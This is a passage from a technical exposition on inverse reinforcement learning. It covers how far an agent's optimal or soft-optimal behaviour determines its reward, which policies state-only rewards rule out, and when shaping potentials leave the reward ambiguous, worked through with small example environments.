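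Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion depends heavily on the assumed form of the errors and on unlimited data. Many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the gaps.

### Lotteries and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility

A lottery over histories yields each of several histories with a stated probability. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain consistency conditions, that person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique up to positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive number and adding any constant preserves the ranking of lotteries, but no other change does. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related by a transformation of this kind.

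For an agent that ranks lotteries by expected return, the return $G$ is the utility function. The agent's preferences therefore determine $G$ up to multiplying it by a positive constant $c$ and adding a constant $k$. Skalse and colleagues express these changes to the return as changes to the reward at each step. Multiplying every return by $c$ corresponds to multiplying the reward by $c$, and adding $k$ corresponds, as before, to shaping with a potential of $-k$ at every starting state.

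An agent in an environment also chooses between lotteries, since each policy makes some histories more probable than others. But an exactly optimal policy reveals only which of the available lotteries is best, and the environment may never offer the most informative ones. An agent that sets out for the Café cannot choose to end up at the Library, so its behaviour does not reveal which outcome it would prefer, though it could tell us in a hypothetical choice between lotteries.

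Lottery preferences and soft-optimal behaviour together therefore determine more about the reward than either does alone. The preferences show how the reward for an action depends on the next state, and the behaviour adds the scale, provided that the reward influences the agent's choices at all. Neither source provides both. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each is affected by a change to the reward that does not affect the other.

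### A soft-optimal policy and its rewards

For a soft-optimal agent with a state-action reward, there is an explicit formula for every reward that fits. Cao and colleagues derive it from the agent's choice rule. Taking logarithms of that rule and writing out the action value gives

$$\lambda \log \pi(a|s) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] - V(s).$$

An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ lacks only $R$ and $V$. If they also knew $V$, they could solve for $R$. Cao and colleagues' theorem says that the policy tells them nothing about $V$. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ of states whatever. Then exactly one state-action reward makes the policy soft-optimal with value function $v$, namely

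$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right].$$

There can be at most one such reward, because the first equation with $V = v$ leaves no choice. It remains to show that an agent with this reward really has the value function $v$. Let $V$ be its actual value function and let $d(s) = (V(s) - v(s))/\lambda$. Substituting the reward into the formula for a soft-optimal agent's value function gives

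$$e^{d(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, e^{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[d(s')]}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average whose exponents all lie between $\gamma$ times the smallest value of $d$ and $\gamma$ times the largest, so $d(s)$ does too. The smallest value of $d$ is then at least $\gamma$ times itself, so it cannot be negative when $\gamma$ is below 1. Likewise, the largest value is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it cannot be positive. So $d$ is zero everywhere and $V = v$. The choice rule then gives back the policy $\pi$.

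The theorem implies that every fully mixed policy, meaning one that sometimes takes each available action in every state, is soft-optimal for some state-action reward. Assuming that an agent is soft-optimal for a state-action reward therefore excludes only policies that never take some available action in some state. Such a policy would need an infinite penalty on that action, because $\log \pi(a|s)$ falls without limit as the action's probability approaches zero.

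Cao and colleagues also explain the remaining ambiguity by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a state-action reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, the values $v(s)$, one for each state. For the four places, there are eight rewards, four independent frequencies and four free numbers.

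The next table applies the formula to the agent that goes from Home or Office to the Café 71% of the time, and from the Café or the Library to Home or Office with equal probability. All three rewards produce exactly this behaviour with $\lambda = 1$.

| | $v = 0$ everywhere | $v$ = 9.82 at Home and Office, 10.53 at the Café, 9.53 at the Library | $v$ = 10 at the Library, 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
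| Home or Office to Café | −0.34 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Home or Office to Library | −1.24 | 0 | −10.24 |
| Café to Home or Office | −0.69 | 1 | −0.69 |
| Library to Home or Office | −0.69 | 0 | 9.31 |

The middle column is the familiar reward of 1 at the Café. Changing $v$ is the same as shaping with the potential $-v$, averaged over next states if the dynamics are random. So the behaviour of a soft-optimal agent in a single environment determines a state-action reward up to shaping. But if the agent is exactly optimal, all the optimality-preserving changes remain possible.

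### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

With $v = 0$, the formula reduces to $R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s)$. Actions the agent takes less often have more negative rewards, and on average the entropy bonus exactly cancels the negative reward. Like Shah's utility function, this reward just restates the policy.

In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove that it still gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. In the first column of the table, starting from Home, always choosing the Café has a return of −5.08 and always choosing the Library has a return of −9.82. The difference is 4.74, the same as under the reward of 1 at the Café. We can therefore find out which of two policies would serve the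 agent better, and by how much, without determining the agent's reward.

To single out one reward, an analyst needs one further assumption for each state. Economists often assume that they know the reward for a reference action, for instance, that declining every offer gives a reward of zero. More generally, van der Laan and colleagues show that fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy leaves exactly one reward that fits the behaviour.

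The assumption may be wrong, and the analyst cannot detect the mistake from behaviour. Suppose an analyst assumes zero reward for going to the Library from Home or the Office, and for going Home from the Café or the Library. The only reward function that fits then gives 0.9 for going to the Café and zero for every other move. If the agent actually gets 1 at the Café, the analyst has placed the reward one step too early and discounted it to 0.9.

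### General state and action spaces

The formula also holds when there are infinitely many states, where counting free numbers no longer works. Van der Laan and colleagues state it for general state spaces with finitely many actions and an unlimited horizon. Adding $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$ to the reward, for any bounded function $c$ of states, leaves the policy unchanged, and every bounded reward that produces the same policy can be obtained this way. The freely chosen function $c$ replaces the $n$ free numbers of the finite case.

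*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also allows a continuum of actions, such as the angles to which a driver can turn a steering wheel. Each exact angle has probability zero, so changing the reward at a single angle has no effect on behaviour. In the paper, rewards are bounded and histories have a fixed length. The free function can then differ from one time step to the next, but it must be zero once the history has ended.

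The paper also gives a test for whether an observer could detect a given change to the reward. The test uses the expected return of each action, calculated as if the change were the agent's entire reward, with no entropy bonus and with the agent keeping its present policy after that action. The change is undetectable exactly when, in each state the agent reaches, all the actions it might take next have the same expected return, except in a set of cases with probability zero.

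## Which behaviours a state-only reward rules out

In the environment with four places, a state-action reward can make any deterministic policy the only optimal one. A state-only reward has four numbers instead of eight, which suggests that it fits fewer policies, but for an exactly optimal agent that depends on how "fit" is defined.

### The condition for optimality

Ng and Russell began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For state-only rewards, the condition takes two steps to derive. In the first, $R(s)$ cancels when we compare actions in the same state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, concludes that a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when its action in each state leads to at least as high an average value as any other action would:

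$$P_\pi V \ge P_a V \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $V$ lists the policy's value in each state. Row $s$ of the matrix $P_a$ contains the probabilities of the next states after action $a$ is taken in state $s$. The matrix $P_\pi$ contains the corresponding probabilities when the policy chooses the action. The inequality must hold in every row.

The second step expresses $V$ in terms of the reward. Since $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, we have $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives Ng and Russell's inequality:

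$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \cdots$, so its entries are discounted visit counts. An agent that starts at Home and alternates between Home and the Café makes 5.26 discounted visits to Home and 4.74 to the Café. The inequality weights each visit by the reward at that place, then compares the total after the policy's action with the total after a single deviation from it.

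Discounted visits always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 in the example, so under a constant reward the two sides of the inequality are equal for every policy. Restricting rewards to states therefore rules out no behaviour if we require only that the behaviour be optimal.

Forbidding constant rewards would not help. Suppose Home and Office give a reward of 1 and the Café and the Library give 0. Every history alternates between the two pairs, so all policies again have the same return from each start. The requirement must therefore concern the behaviour itself. A policy is strictly optimal if, in every state, its action has a higher expected return than every other action.

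### Four of the sixteen policies

Each of the four places offers two moves, so there are $2^4 = 16$ deterministic policies. Consider an agent that strictly prefers the Café when it is at Home and the Library when it is at the Office. With a state-only reward, its choice at Home requires

$$R(\text{Home}) + 0.9\,V(\text{Café}) > R(\text{Home}) + 0.9\,V(\text{Library}),$$

so the Café must have a higher value than the Library. Its choice at the Office requires the opposite. The Café would have to be worth both more and less than the Library, so no state-only reward makes this agent's policy strictly optimal.

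For the same reason, the agent can't strictly prefer Home when it is at the Café and the Office when it is at the Library. A strictly optimal policy must therefore choose the same destination from Home as from the Office, and the same destination from the Café as from the Library. Only four of the 16 policies do both, and each is strictly optimal for some state-only reward. For instance, if the Café and Home each give 1 and the other two places give 0, the strictly optimal policy is to always choose the Café and always return Home. With state-action rewards, every one of the 16 policies is strictly optimal for some reward.

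One of the twelve excluded policies is a night watchman's round from Home to the Café, the Office, the Library and back to Home. He goes on from the Office to the Library because he has just been to the Café, but a state that records only his present location leaves this out. A later section covers what happens when the Café is split into two states.

### Circular preferences

The same reasoning works in any environment where each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. When a strictly optimal agent with a state-only reward chooses an action, the state it moves to must have a higher value than the other states it could have moved to. These comparisons cannot form a cycle.

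The converse is also true. If the comparisons do not form a circle, we can choose numbers $V(s)$ that agree with all of them and set

$$R(s) = V(s) - \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right].$$

An optimal agent with this reward has the value function $V$, so it makes the choices we started from. The formula also covers actions with random results. A deterministic policy is strictly optimal for some state-only reward if and only if there is a function $V$ of states such that, in every state, the policy's action gives a higher expected value of $V$ at the next state than any other action does. This condition doesn't involve the discount factor, so the restriction excludes the same policies for every $\gamma$ above zero.

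Suppose the fruit trader from the first section can either keep the current fruit or swap it, and the state is the fruit the trader holds, leaving out the small fees. If the trader strictly prefers every swap, the three comparisons form a circle, so no state-only reward fits. No state-only reward fits a trader who always strictly prefers to keep the current fruit either, because the comparisons then form the same circle in the opposite direction.

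The other six policies are all possible under a state-only reward. One is to swap apples for quinces and quinces for pears, then keep the pear. A reward of 1 for holding a pear and 0 for holding either of the other fruits makes the pear worth 10, the quince 9 and the apple 8.1. The trader prefers a quince to an apple, even though both have a reward of 0, because the quince is one swap closer to a pear.

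How much the restriction excludes varies greatly between environments:

| Environment | Deterministic policies | Strictly optimal for some state-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| One choice between two places, where the agent then stays | 2 | 2 |
| Three fruits, with the option to keep or swap | 8 | 6 |
| The four places | 16 | 4 |
| Four places, with the option to stay or go to any other | 256 | 4 |

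In the last environment, every place offers the same four destinations, so the agent must always choose the one with the highest value. In the first, the agent makes only one choice, so that choice can't conflict with another.

If every state of a finite environment offers at least two actions, the restriction always excludes some policy. Pick two actions in each of the $n$ states and subtract the next-state probabilities of the second from those of the first. The entries of each of the resulting $n$ vectors add up to zero, so the vectors lie in a space of $n-1$ dimensions, and some weighted sum of them is zero with at least one nonzero weight. Where a weight is negative, swap the two actions to make it positive. If a policy that takes the first action of each pair were strictly optimal, each vector would give a positive number when multiplied by $V$, and so would the weighted sum, which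 is impossible because that sum is zero.

### Behaviour from a single starting place

These counts require the agent's choice to be strictly best in every state, including states it never visits, but an observer might care only about what the agent does from its starting state. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes behaviour from a given start by its discounted visits to each state. The paper calls such a visit distribution non-dominated if some state-only reward and discount factor give it a strictly higher return than every other visit distribution available from that start.

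From Home, the 16 policies produce only eight different visit distributions, because policies that differ only in places the agent never reaches produce the same visits. Four of the eight are non-dominated. In each, the agent ends up alternating between two places. It always chooses the Café or always chooses the Library, and it always returns to Home or always goes on to the Office.

Twelve of the 16 policies produce one of these four patterns. An agent that would go to the Café from Home and to the Library from the Office is among them if it always returns Home from the Café, because it never reaches the Office, where its choice would reveal the conflict. The watchman is still ruled out. So a state-only reward rules out twelve policies if we know what the agent would do everywhere, but only four if we just see what it does starting from Home.

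### Soft-optimal agents

A state-only reward that fits a soft-optimal agent has to match the gaps between action values, and not just their order. For two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state, the reward $R(s)$ cancels as before, and the choice rule gives

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = \gamma\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,a\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,b\right]\Bigr).$$

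Only $V$ is unknown here. Comparing each action with one reference action in every state gives a system of linear equations in $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that a fully mixed policy is soft-optimal for some state-only reward if and only if this system has a solution.

The equation above shows that the system has a solution if a state-only reward fits. Conversely, if some function $v$ solves the system, the formula from the previous section turns $v$ into a reward that makes the policy soft-optimal. Only two terms in that formula involve the action, $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$ and $-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s') \mid s,a\right]$. Because $v$ solves the system, their sum is the same for every action in a state, so the reward depends only on the state.

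For the four places, the equations at Home and at the Office both have $\gamma\,(V(\text{Café}) - V(\text{Library}))$ on the right, so the odds of choosing the Café over the Library must be the same in both places. Likewise, the odds of choosing Home over the Office must be the same at the Café and at the Library. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and an agent goes to the Café 71% of the time from Home but 60% from the Office. The first frequency requires the Café to be worth 1 more than the Library, and the second requires it to be worth only 0.45 more. No state-only reward fits both frequencies, even though the agent prefers the Café in both places and an exactly optimal agent with the same preferences would pass the test.

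For the fruit trader, the differences in value around the circle add up to zero, so the odds of swapping rather than keeping each of the three fruits must multiply to 1. If the trader swaps apples with odds of 2 to 1 and quinces with 3 to 1, the odds of swapping pears must be 1 to 6.

Cao and colleagues remark that the existence of a solution is a non-trivial assumption, because there are more equations than unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, $n(k-1)$ of the equations aren't trivially true. There are $n$ unknown values, but adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, so the system effectively has only $n-1$ unknowns. With two or more actions per state, that is always too few to fit every policy. If we picked the action frequencies at random from a continuous range, the probability that a state-only reward would fit them is zero. By contrast, every fully mixed policy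 has a state-action reward that fits it.

An observer can run this test without knowing $\lambda$ or $\gamma$, as long as both are positive, because changing either only rescales the solution. But frequencies estimated from a finite record would almost never satisfy the equations exactly, even if the agent had a state-only reward, so the observer would have to judge whether they come close enough. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values by least squares, which in a way makes the resulting reward depend on the action as little as possible. For the agent with frequencies of 71% and 60%, the least-squares solution makes the Café worth about 0.73 more than the Library. That leaves an extra reward of about 0.25 for choosing the Café over the Library at Home, and about 0.25 for the opposite choice at the Office.

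If one state-only reward fits the behaviour, others may too. Kang notes that whether they differ by more than an added constant depends on the transition dynamics, which the next section covers.

### Actions with the same result

If two actions in a state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the right-hand side of the equation is zero, so a soft-optimal agent with a state-only reward must take them equally often. For example, if the agent can walk or cycle from Home to the Café, and the state records only where it ends up, it must walk as often as it cycles. For an exactly optimal agent, the two actions tie, so always walking can never be strictly optimal.

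A state-only reward therefore cannot explain why a creature only twitches, at least if a twitch leaves it in the same state as lying still. An exactly optimal creature would have no reason to prefer twitching, and a soft-optimal one choosing between the two would have to twitch exactly half the time.

A state-only reward also constrains how an agent treats actions with random results. Suppose the agent can go straight to the Café, go straight to the Library, or take a bus that goes to each half the time. The value of taking the bus is then the average of the values of the other two actions, so an exactly optimal agent never strictly prefers the bus to both. For a soft-optimal agent, the frequency of taking the bus must be the geometric mean of the other two frequencies. If it goes straight to the Café four times as often as to the Library, it must take the bus twice as often as it goes straight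 to the Library. An agent that enjoys the ride, or likes not knowing where it will end up, breaks this rule.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Even rewards that may depend on the action cannot capture every behaviour. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who knows what an agent should do and looks for a reward to make it do so. Their Markov rewards may depend on the state, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state, but not on earlier history. The designer may specify a task as a set of acceptable deterministic policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length. For each kind of task, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures.

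Their main example has two states with two actions in each, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. In each state, the two policies take different actions, so a reward that makes both policies optimal must make both actions optimal there. Every combination of actions is then optimal, including the two unacceptable policies, which take the same action in both states. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) restates this result for state-action rewards. It contrasts the task with always taking the first action, which a designer can express by giving that action a high reward in both states.

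A state-action reward could make either of the two acceptable policies uniquely optimal, but it can't make both optimal while excluding the others. This example, with two states and two actions, shows that explaining one agent's behaviour with a reward is different from using a reward to express a rule that several behaviours satisfy.

The same example works for histories. Suppose the agent visits state $x$ and then state $y$, and the designer wants it to take different actions, $a$ and $b$, in the two. The returns of the four possible histories satisfy

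$$G(a,b) + G(b,a) = G(a,a) + G(b,b),$$

because each side contains every state-action reward once, with the same discounting. So the two histories on the left can't both have higher returns than the two on the right. A utility function over whole histories could rank the four in any order. Writing goals as rewards per step therefore already excludes some preferences over histories, before we restrict the rewards to states.

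Abel and colleagues also show that the task of always moving in the same direction is inexpressible on a grid where the state is the agent's position and any of the four directions will do. If the four policies that each keep to one direction were all optimal from every position, every direction would be optimal everywhere, so a zigzag would be optimal too.

Some of the failures arise only from how Abel and colleagues compare policies. They use the value at the starting state, and require every acceptable policy to have a higher value there than every other policy. If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, their values at the start are equal, so no reward can make one acceptable and the other not. The task of taking different actions in the two states remains inexpressible even if we compare the policies in all states.

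### How often a task is inexpressible

Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a Markov reward expressing a task in a given finite environment, or determine that none exists. As in Ng and Russell's inequality, a policy's return is its discounted visits multiplied by the rewards, so requiring one policy to be better than another imposes a linear inequality on the rewards. A standard linear program can then search for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities.

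For a set of acceptable policies, the program needs to compare them only with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, which Abel and colleagues call the fringe. Improving any unacceptable policy one state at a time can make it optimal. If the acceptable policies are all better than the fringe, this series of improvements must pass through the fringe before reaching the optimum, so the starting policy must also be worse than the acceptable ones. The method relies on rewards that can take any value. If the rewards may take only finitely many values, a version of the problem with rewards for the next state is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

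To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on each. Unless they were varying these numbers, the environments had four states and three actions, and so 81 deterministic policies, with randomly chosen dynamics. Each data point used 200 random sets. They varied six features:

- the number of states
- the number of actions
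- the discount factor
- the randomness of the dynamics
- the number of acceptable policies
- how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

In nearly all cases, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies differed more. This fits the explanation above, since very different policies together make many actions optimal, which allows more unwanted combinations. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

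More sets were expressible under a weaker requirement, which lets acceptable policies have different values as long as they are all better than every unacceptable one. Suppose the only unacceptable policy in the example with two states and two actions is to take the second action in both states. No reward makes exactly the other three policies optimal, but if the first action has the higher reward in each state, all three are better than the fourth. The experiment varied six features but not what the reward could depend on, so it doesn't measure how many more sets would become inexpressible if rewards could depend only on the state.

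A second experiment used a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a wall. With probability 0.35, the agent slipped and moved at right angles to its chosen direction. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the agent chose a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained Q-learners 50 times with a reward their algorithm had designed for these policies, and compared them with learners that got the usual reward of +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. With the designed reward, the learners quickly reached an acceptable policy. With the usual reward, they came close to one but did not match it exactly, because that reward made slightly different policies optimal. A behaviour that isn't optimal under the obvious reward for a task may therefore still be optimal under a different reward.

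## How far behaviour pins down a state-only reward

If a soft-optimal agent's behaviour fits one state-action reward, it also fits every shaped version of that reward. Restricting rewards to states rules out most shaped versions, because shaping adds a term that depends on where the agent goes next, and therefore usually on its action. In some environments, this restriction is enough for behaviour to determine the reward up to an added constant. In others, including the four places, some shaped versions still depend only on the state, and two state-only rewards that produce the same behaviour can differ in which place is best.

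### The potentials that survive

Suppose that a state-only reward $R$ fits the behaviour, and that we shape it with a potential $\Phi$. The expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\right] - \Phi(s).$$

Only the middle term can depend on the action, so the shaped reward is state-only exactly when, in every state, the expected potential of the next state is the same for all actions. For a soft-optimal agent, these potentials account for all the remaining ambiguity, because behaviour determines even a state-action reward up to shaping.

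If each action leads to a single state, the condition is that $\Phi$ is equal at all the states the agent can move to from any given state. A potential of 10 at the Café alone violates the condition, because it adds 9 to the reward at Home if the agent goes to the Café and nothing if it goes to the Library. A potential of 10 at both the Café and the Library satisfies it, because it adds 9 at Home and at the Office and subtracts 10 at the Café and the Library, wherever the agent goes next.

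| | Original reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 9 |
| Office | 0 | 9 |
| Café | 1 | −9 |
| Library | 0 | −10 |

If an agent starts at Home, the extra 9s and the lost 10s each add up to about 47.4 after discounting, whatever the agent does, so they cancel.

The Café is the best place under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, Home and the Office are far better than the Café, which is only less bad than the Library. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour which reward is right, because the agent never gets to choose between Home and the Café.

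Behaviour does determine the difference between the rewards at the Café and the Library. Suppose the agent goes from Home to the Café 80% of the time and $\lambda = 1$. The odds are 4 to 1, so the Café's value exceeds the Library's by $\ln 4 / 0.9$, or about 1.54. The same onward moves are available from both places, so the whole difference must come from their rewards. Every state-only reward that fits the behaviour is therefore about 1.54 higher at the Café than at the Library.

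Skalse and colleagues discuss rewards with restricted arguments in an appendix. They conclude that, in most environments, restricting rewards to states reduces the available shaping but does not eliminate it. For example, a constant potential is still available, though it only adds the same amount to every reward. They say that the other available potentials depend on the network structure of the environment.

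### Linked states

Cao and colleagues work out what that structure must be. Two states are linked if they can follow the same state under different actions, or if a chain of such pairs joins them. The Café and the Library are linked because both can follow Home. Home and the Office are linked because both can follow the Café. No chain joins the two pairs, so the four places form two linked classes.

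When each action has a single destination, a surviving potential must have the same value at any two linked states. If all the states are linked, only constant potentials survive. Otherwise, a potential that is 10 on one linked class and 0 elsewhere also survives. This is the simpler case of Cao and colleagues' Corollary 4, which states that when some state-only reward fits the behaviour, the behaviour determines it up to an added constant if and only if all the states are linked.

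Under their Corollary 3, which also covers actions with random results, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of states whose expected value at the next state never depends on the action. The "only if" part relies on the fact that a potential $\Phi$ that varies between states cannot change every reward by the same amount. To prove this, let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest values of $\Phi$. Where $\Phi$ is highest, shaping adds at most $\gamma M - M = -(1-\gamma)M$. Where it is lowest, shaping adds at least $-(1-\gamma)m$, which is larger, so the two states' rewards change by different amounts.

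Cao and colleagues also describe the undetectable change without using potentials. Suppose the agent always moves from any state in one set to a state in a second set, and can enter the second set only from the first. Then adding $c$ to the rewards in the first set and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from those in the second does not affect behaviour. With $c = 9$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is the change of 9 and −10 in the table. A state in both sets gets both changes.

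Such overlaps occur in environments that don't alternate. Cao and colleagues use one with states $A$, $B$ and $C$ to illustrate a different result. From $A$ the agent can go to $B$ or $C$, from $B$ it must go to $A$, and from $C$ it must go to $B$. $B$ and $C$ are linked, and $A$ forms a separate class. A potential of 10 at $B$ and $C$ adds 9 to the reward at $A$ and subtracts 10 at $B$ and 1 at $C$.

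So the rewards at $B$ and $C$ change by different amounts, even though the agent chooses between them. Suppose it chooses them equally often and $\lambda = 1$. One reward that fits this behaviour is −0.69 at $A$ and 0 at both $B$ and $C$, and another is 8.31 at $A$, −10 at $B$ and −1 at $C$. The second reward is much higher at $C$ than at $B$, but going to $C$ delays the return to $A$, where the reward is highest. The agent's behaviour shows that the two options have equal value, but not whether $B$ and $C$ have equal rewards or one has a higher reward but is further from $A$.

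### When actions have uncertain results

The idea of linked states comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted rewards that would still produce good behaviour after the dynamics changed. They argued that if the true reward depends only on the state, and all states are linked, then any state-only reward that explains the behaviour equals the true one up to a constant.

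They define two states as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The definition doesn't mention actions, and Cao and colleagues point out that this makes the condition too weak on some readings. Their counterexample is an environment with one action, which can randomly move the agent from any state to any other. All the states are linked, but the agent never chooses anything, so we can learn nothing about its reward from its behaviour.

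The gap is in the step where Fu and colleagues show that the shaping term must not depend on the action, and infer that all the states that can follow a given state have the same potential. That inference is sound if each action leads to a single next state, but if transitions are random, only the average potential of the next state has to be the same for every action.

Requiring the linked states to follow from different actions does not solve the problem. Suppose that, wherever it is, an agent can either spend the next step at the Café or board a bus that goes to the Library or the Park with equal probability. The Café is linked to both of the others through different actions, so all three places are linked. But a potential of 0 at the Café, 10 at the Library and −10 at the Park has an expected value of 0 under either action, so its only effect is to subtract 10 from the reward at the Library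 and add 10 at the Park. The agent can't choose between the Library and the Park, so only the average of their rewards affects what it does.

To make links sufficient, Cao and colleagues also require each state to offer at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are states that can follow it. (Probabilities are linearly independent if no action's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'.) With one bus there are two such actions and three possible next places. A second bus that goes to the Library 60% of the time and to the Park 40% of the time supplies the third action, and behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant. Kang likewise points out, in general terms, that it is not enough for the probabilities to depend on the action, because two different distributions over next states can still give a varying potential the same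 average.

Even when the condition holds, recovering the reward may take very precise data. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the Library's reward is 1 higher than the Park's. The second bus is 10 percentage points more likely to reach the Library, so its action value is only $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ higher. When the agent boards a bus, it takes the second one 52.2% of the time. An observer who estimated 53.2% would infer that the rewards differ by 1.4. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policy and dynamics make this kind of sensitivity important in practice. They suggest measuring it by how well conditioned the system of equations is, which is roughly how little its solution changes when the data change slightly.

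The condition on actions is also stricter than necessary, because Corollary 3 combines the comparisons from all states. Fu and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated environments with 16 states, four actions and a reward of 1 in a single state. With four actions, the condition can't hold in any state that can lead to more than four others. But 16 states with four actions give 48 equations for the values, and 15 independent ones are enough. The method recovered the true reward up to a constant when it was restricted to state-only rewards, but found a shaped version when the learned reward could also depend on the action.

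### Letting the agent stay where it is

If the agent in the four places has a third option, to stay where it is, then Home, the Café and the Library can all follow Home, which links them. The Office and the Café can both follow the Office, so the Office is linked to them too. Behaviour then determines a state-only reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues note that adding this option to every state of an ergodic environment (roughly, one where the agent can get from any state to any other) satisfies their condition. It works because staying links each state to every state the agent can move to from there.

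The original and shaped rewards in the table now lead to different behaviour. An agent with the original reward tends to stay at the Café, while an agent with the shaped one tends to stay at Home or the Office.

Suppose an observer is trying to recover a reward that is 1 at the Café and 0 elsewhere, with $\lambda = 1$. From Home, the agent goes to the Café 61.6% of the time, stays 23.3% of the time and goes to the Library 15.1% of the time. The observer doesn't know the value of any state, but can set Home's value to zero and measure the others relative to it. The Café is worth $\ln(61.6/23.3)/0.9$ more than Home, or about 1.08, and the Library is worth about 0.48 less. From the Café, the agent goes to Home and to the Office equally often, so these two have the same value.

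The formula for a soft-optimal agent's reward, applied to staying, then gives

$$R(s) = \lambda \log \pi(\text{stay} \mid s) + (1-\gamma)\,v(s).$$

| | Stays | Value relative to Home | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 23.3% | 0 | −1.46 |
| Office | 23.3% | 0 | −1.46 |
| Café | 56.9% | 1.08 | −0.46 |
| Library | 24.5% | −0.48 | −1.46 |

The inferred reward is 1 higher at the Café than anywhere else, as it should be. The only arbitrary step was setting the value of Home to zero. Setting it to $k$ would raise every value by $k$ and every reward by $0.1k$.

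At Home, the odds of choosing the Café over the Library are about 4.1 to 1 in this example. Without the option to stay, odds of 4 to 1 meant that the Café's reward was 1.54 higher than the Library's. Here a difference of only 1 gives nearly the same odds, because an agent that reaches the Café can stay and collect its reward again.

### How much is free and how much is testable

For environments in which each action has a single destination, these results lead to a simple count, derived here. Let $N$ be the number of states and $C$ the number of linked classes, where a state that is linked to no other counts as a class by itself. Let $D$ be the number of independent log-odds that an observer can measure, which is one fewer than the number of actions in each state, added up over all states. Then:

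- a state-only reward that fits the behaviour leaves $C$ free dimensions, including the added constant;
- the behaviour has to satisfy $D - N + C$ independent restrictions for any state-only reward to fit it.

To derive this, we can use a graph with a point for each state and a line for each measured log-odds, joining the two destinations it compares. Each line gives the difference between the values of its two destinations. There are $D$ lines, and the connected pieces of the graph are the $C$ linked classes. Connecting the states within every class takes $N - C$ lines, which fix all the differences in value within each class. Every other line closes a loop, and the differences around a loop must add up to zero, which restricts the behaviour. Nothing fixes one class's values relative to another's, so one number per class remains free. Each choice of these numbers gives a different reward.

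| Environment | $N$ | $C$ | $D$ | Free dimensions | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two places, where the agent then stays | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| States $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Three fruits, with the option to keep or swap | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The four places | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The four places, with the option to stay | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Four places, with the option to stay or go to any other | 4 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 9 |

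The single restriction for the fruit trader and the two for the four places are the conditions on the odds from the previous section. The first row has no restriction, so every fully mixed policy fits some state-only reward. Even then, the behaviour doesn't determine the reward at the starting place, which the agent leaves immediately and never returns to.

Each option added to the agent's choices gives the observer one more log-odds, which either joins two classes or closes a loop and so adds a restriction on behaviour. Adding options therefore never makes the reward less determined. The option to stay adds four log-odds, one in each of the four places. One of them joins the two classes, and the other three add restrictions. If the number of states and log-odds is fixed, an environment with one more linked class leaves the reward one more free dimension and also rules out more behaviour.

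Kang expects environments with several classes to be common. He writes that deterministic systems with little branching routinely fail to link all their states, as do systems whose states fall into groups that the agent can't move between.

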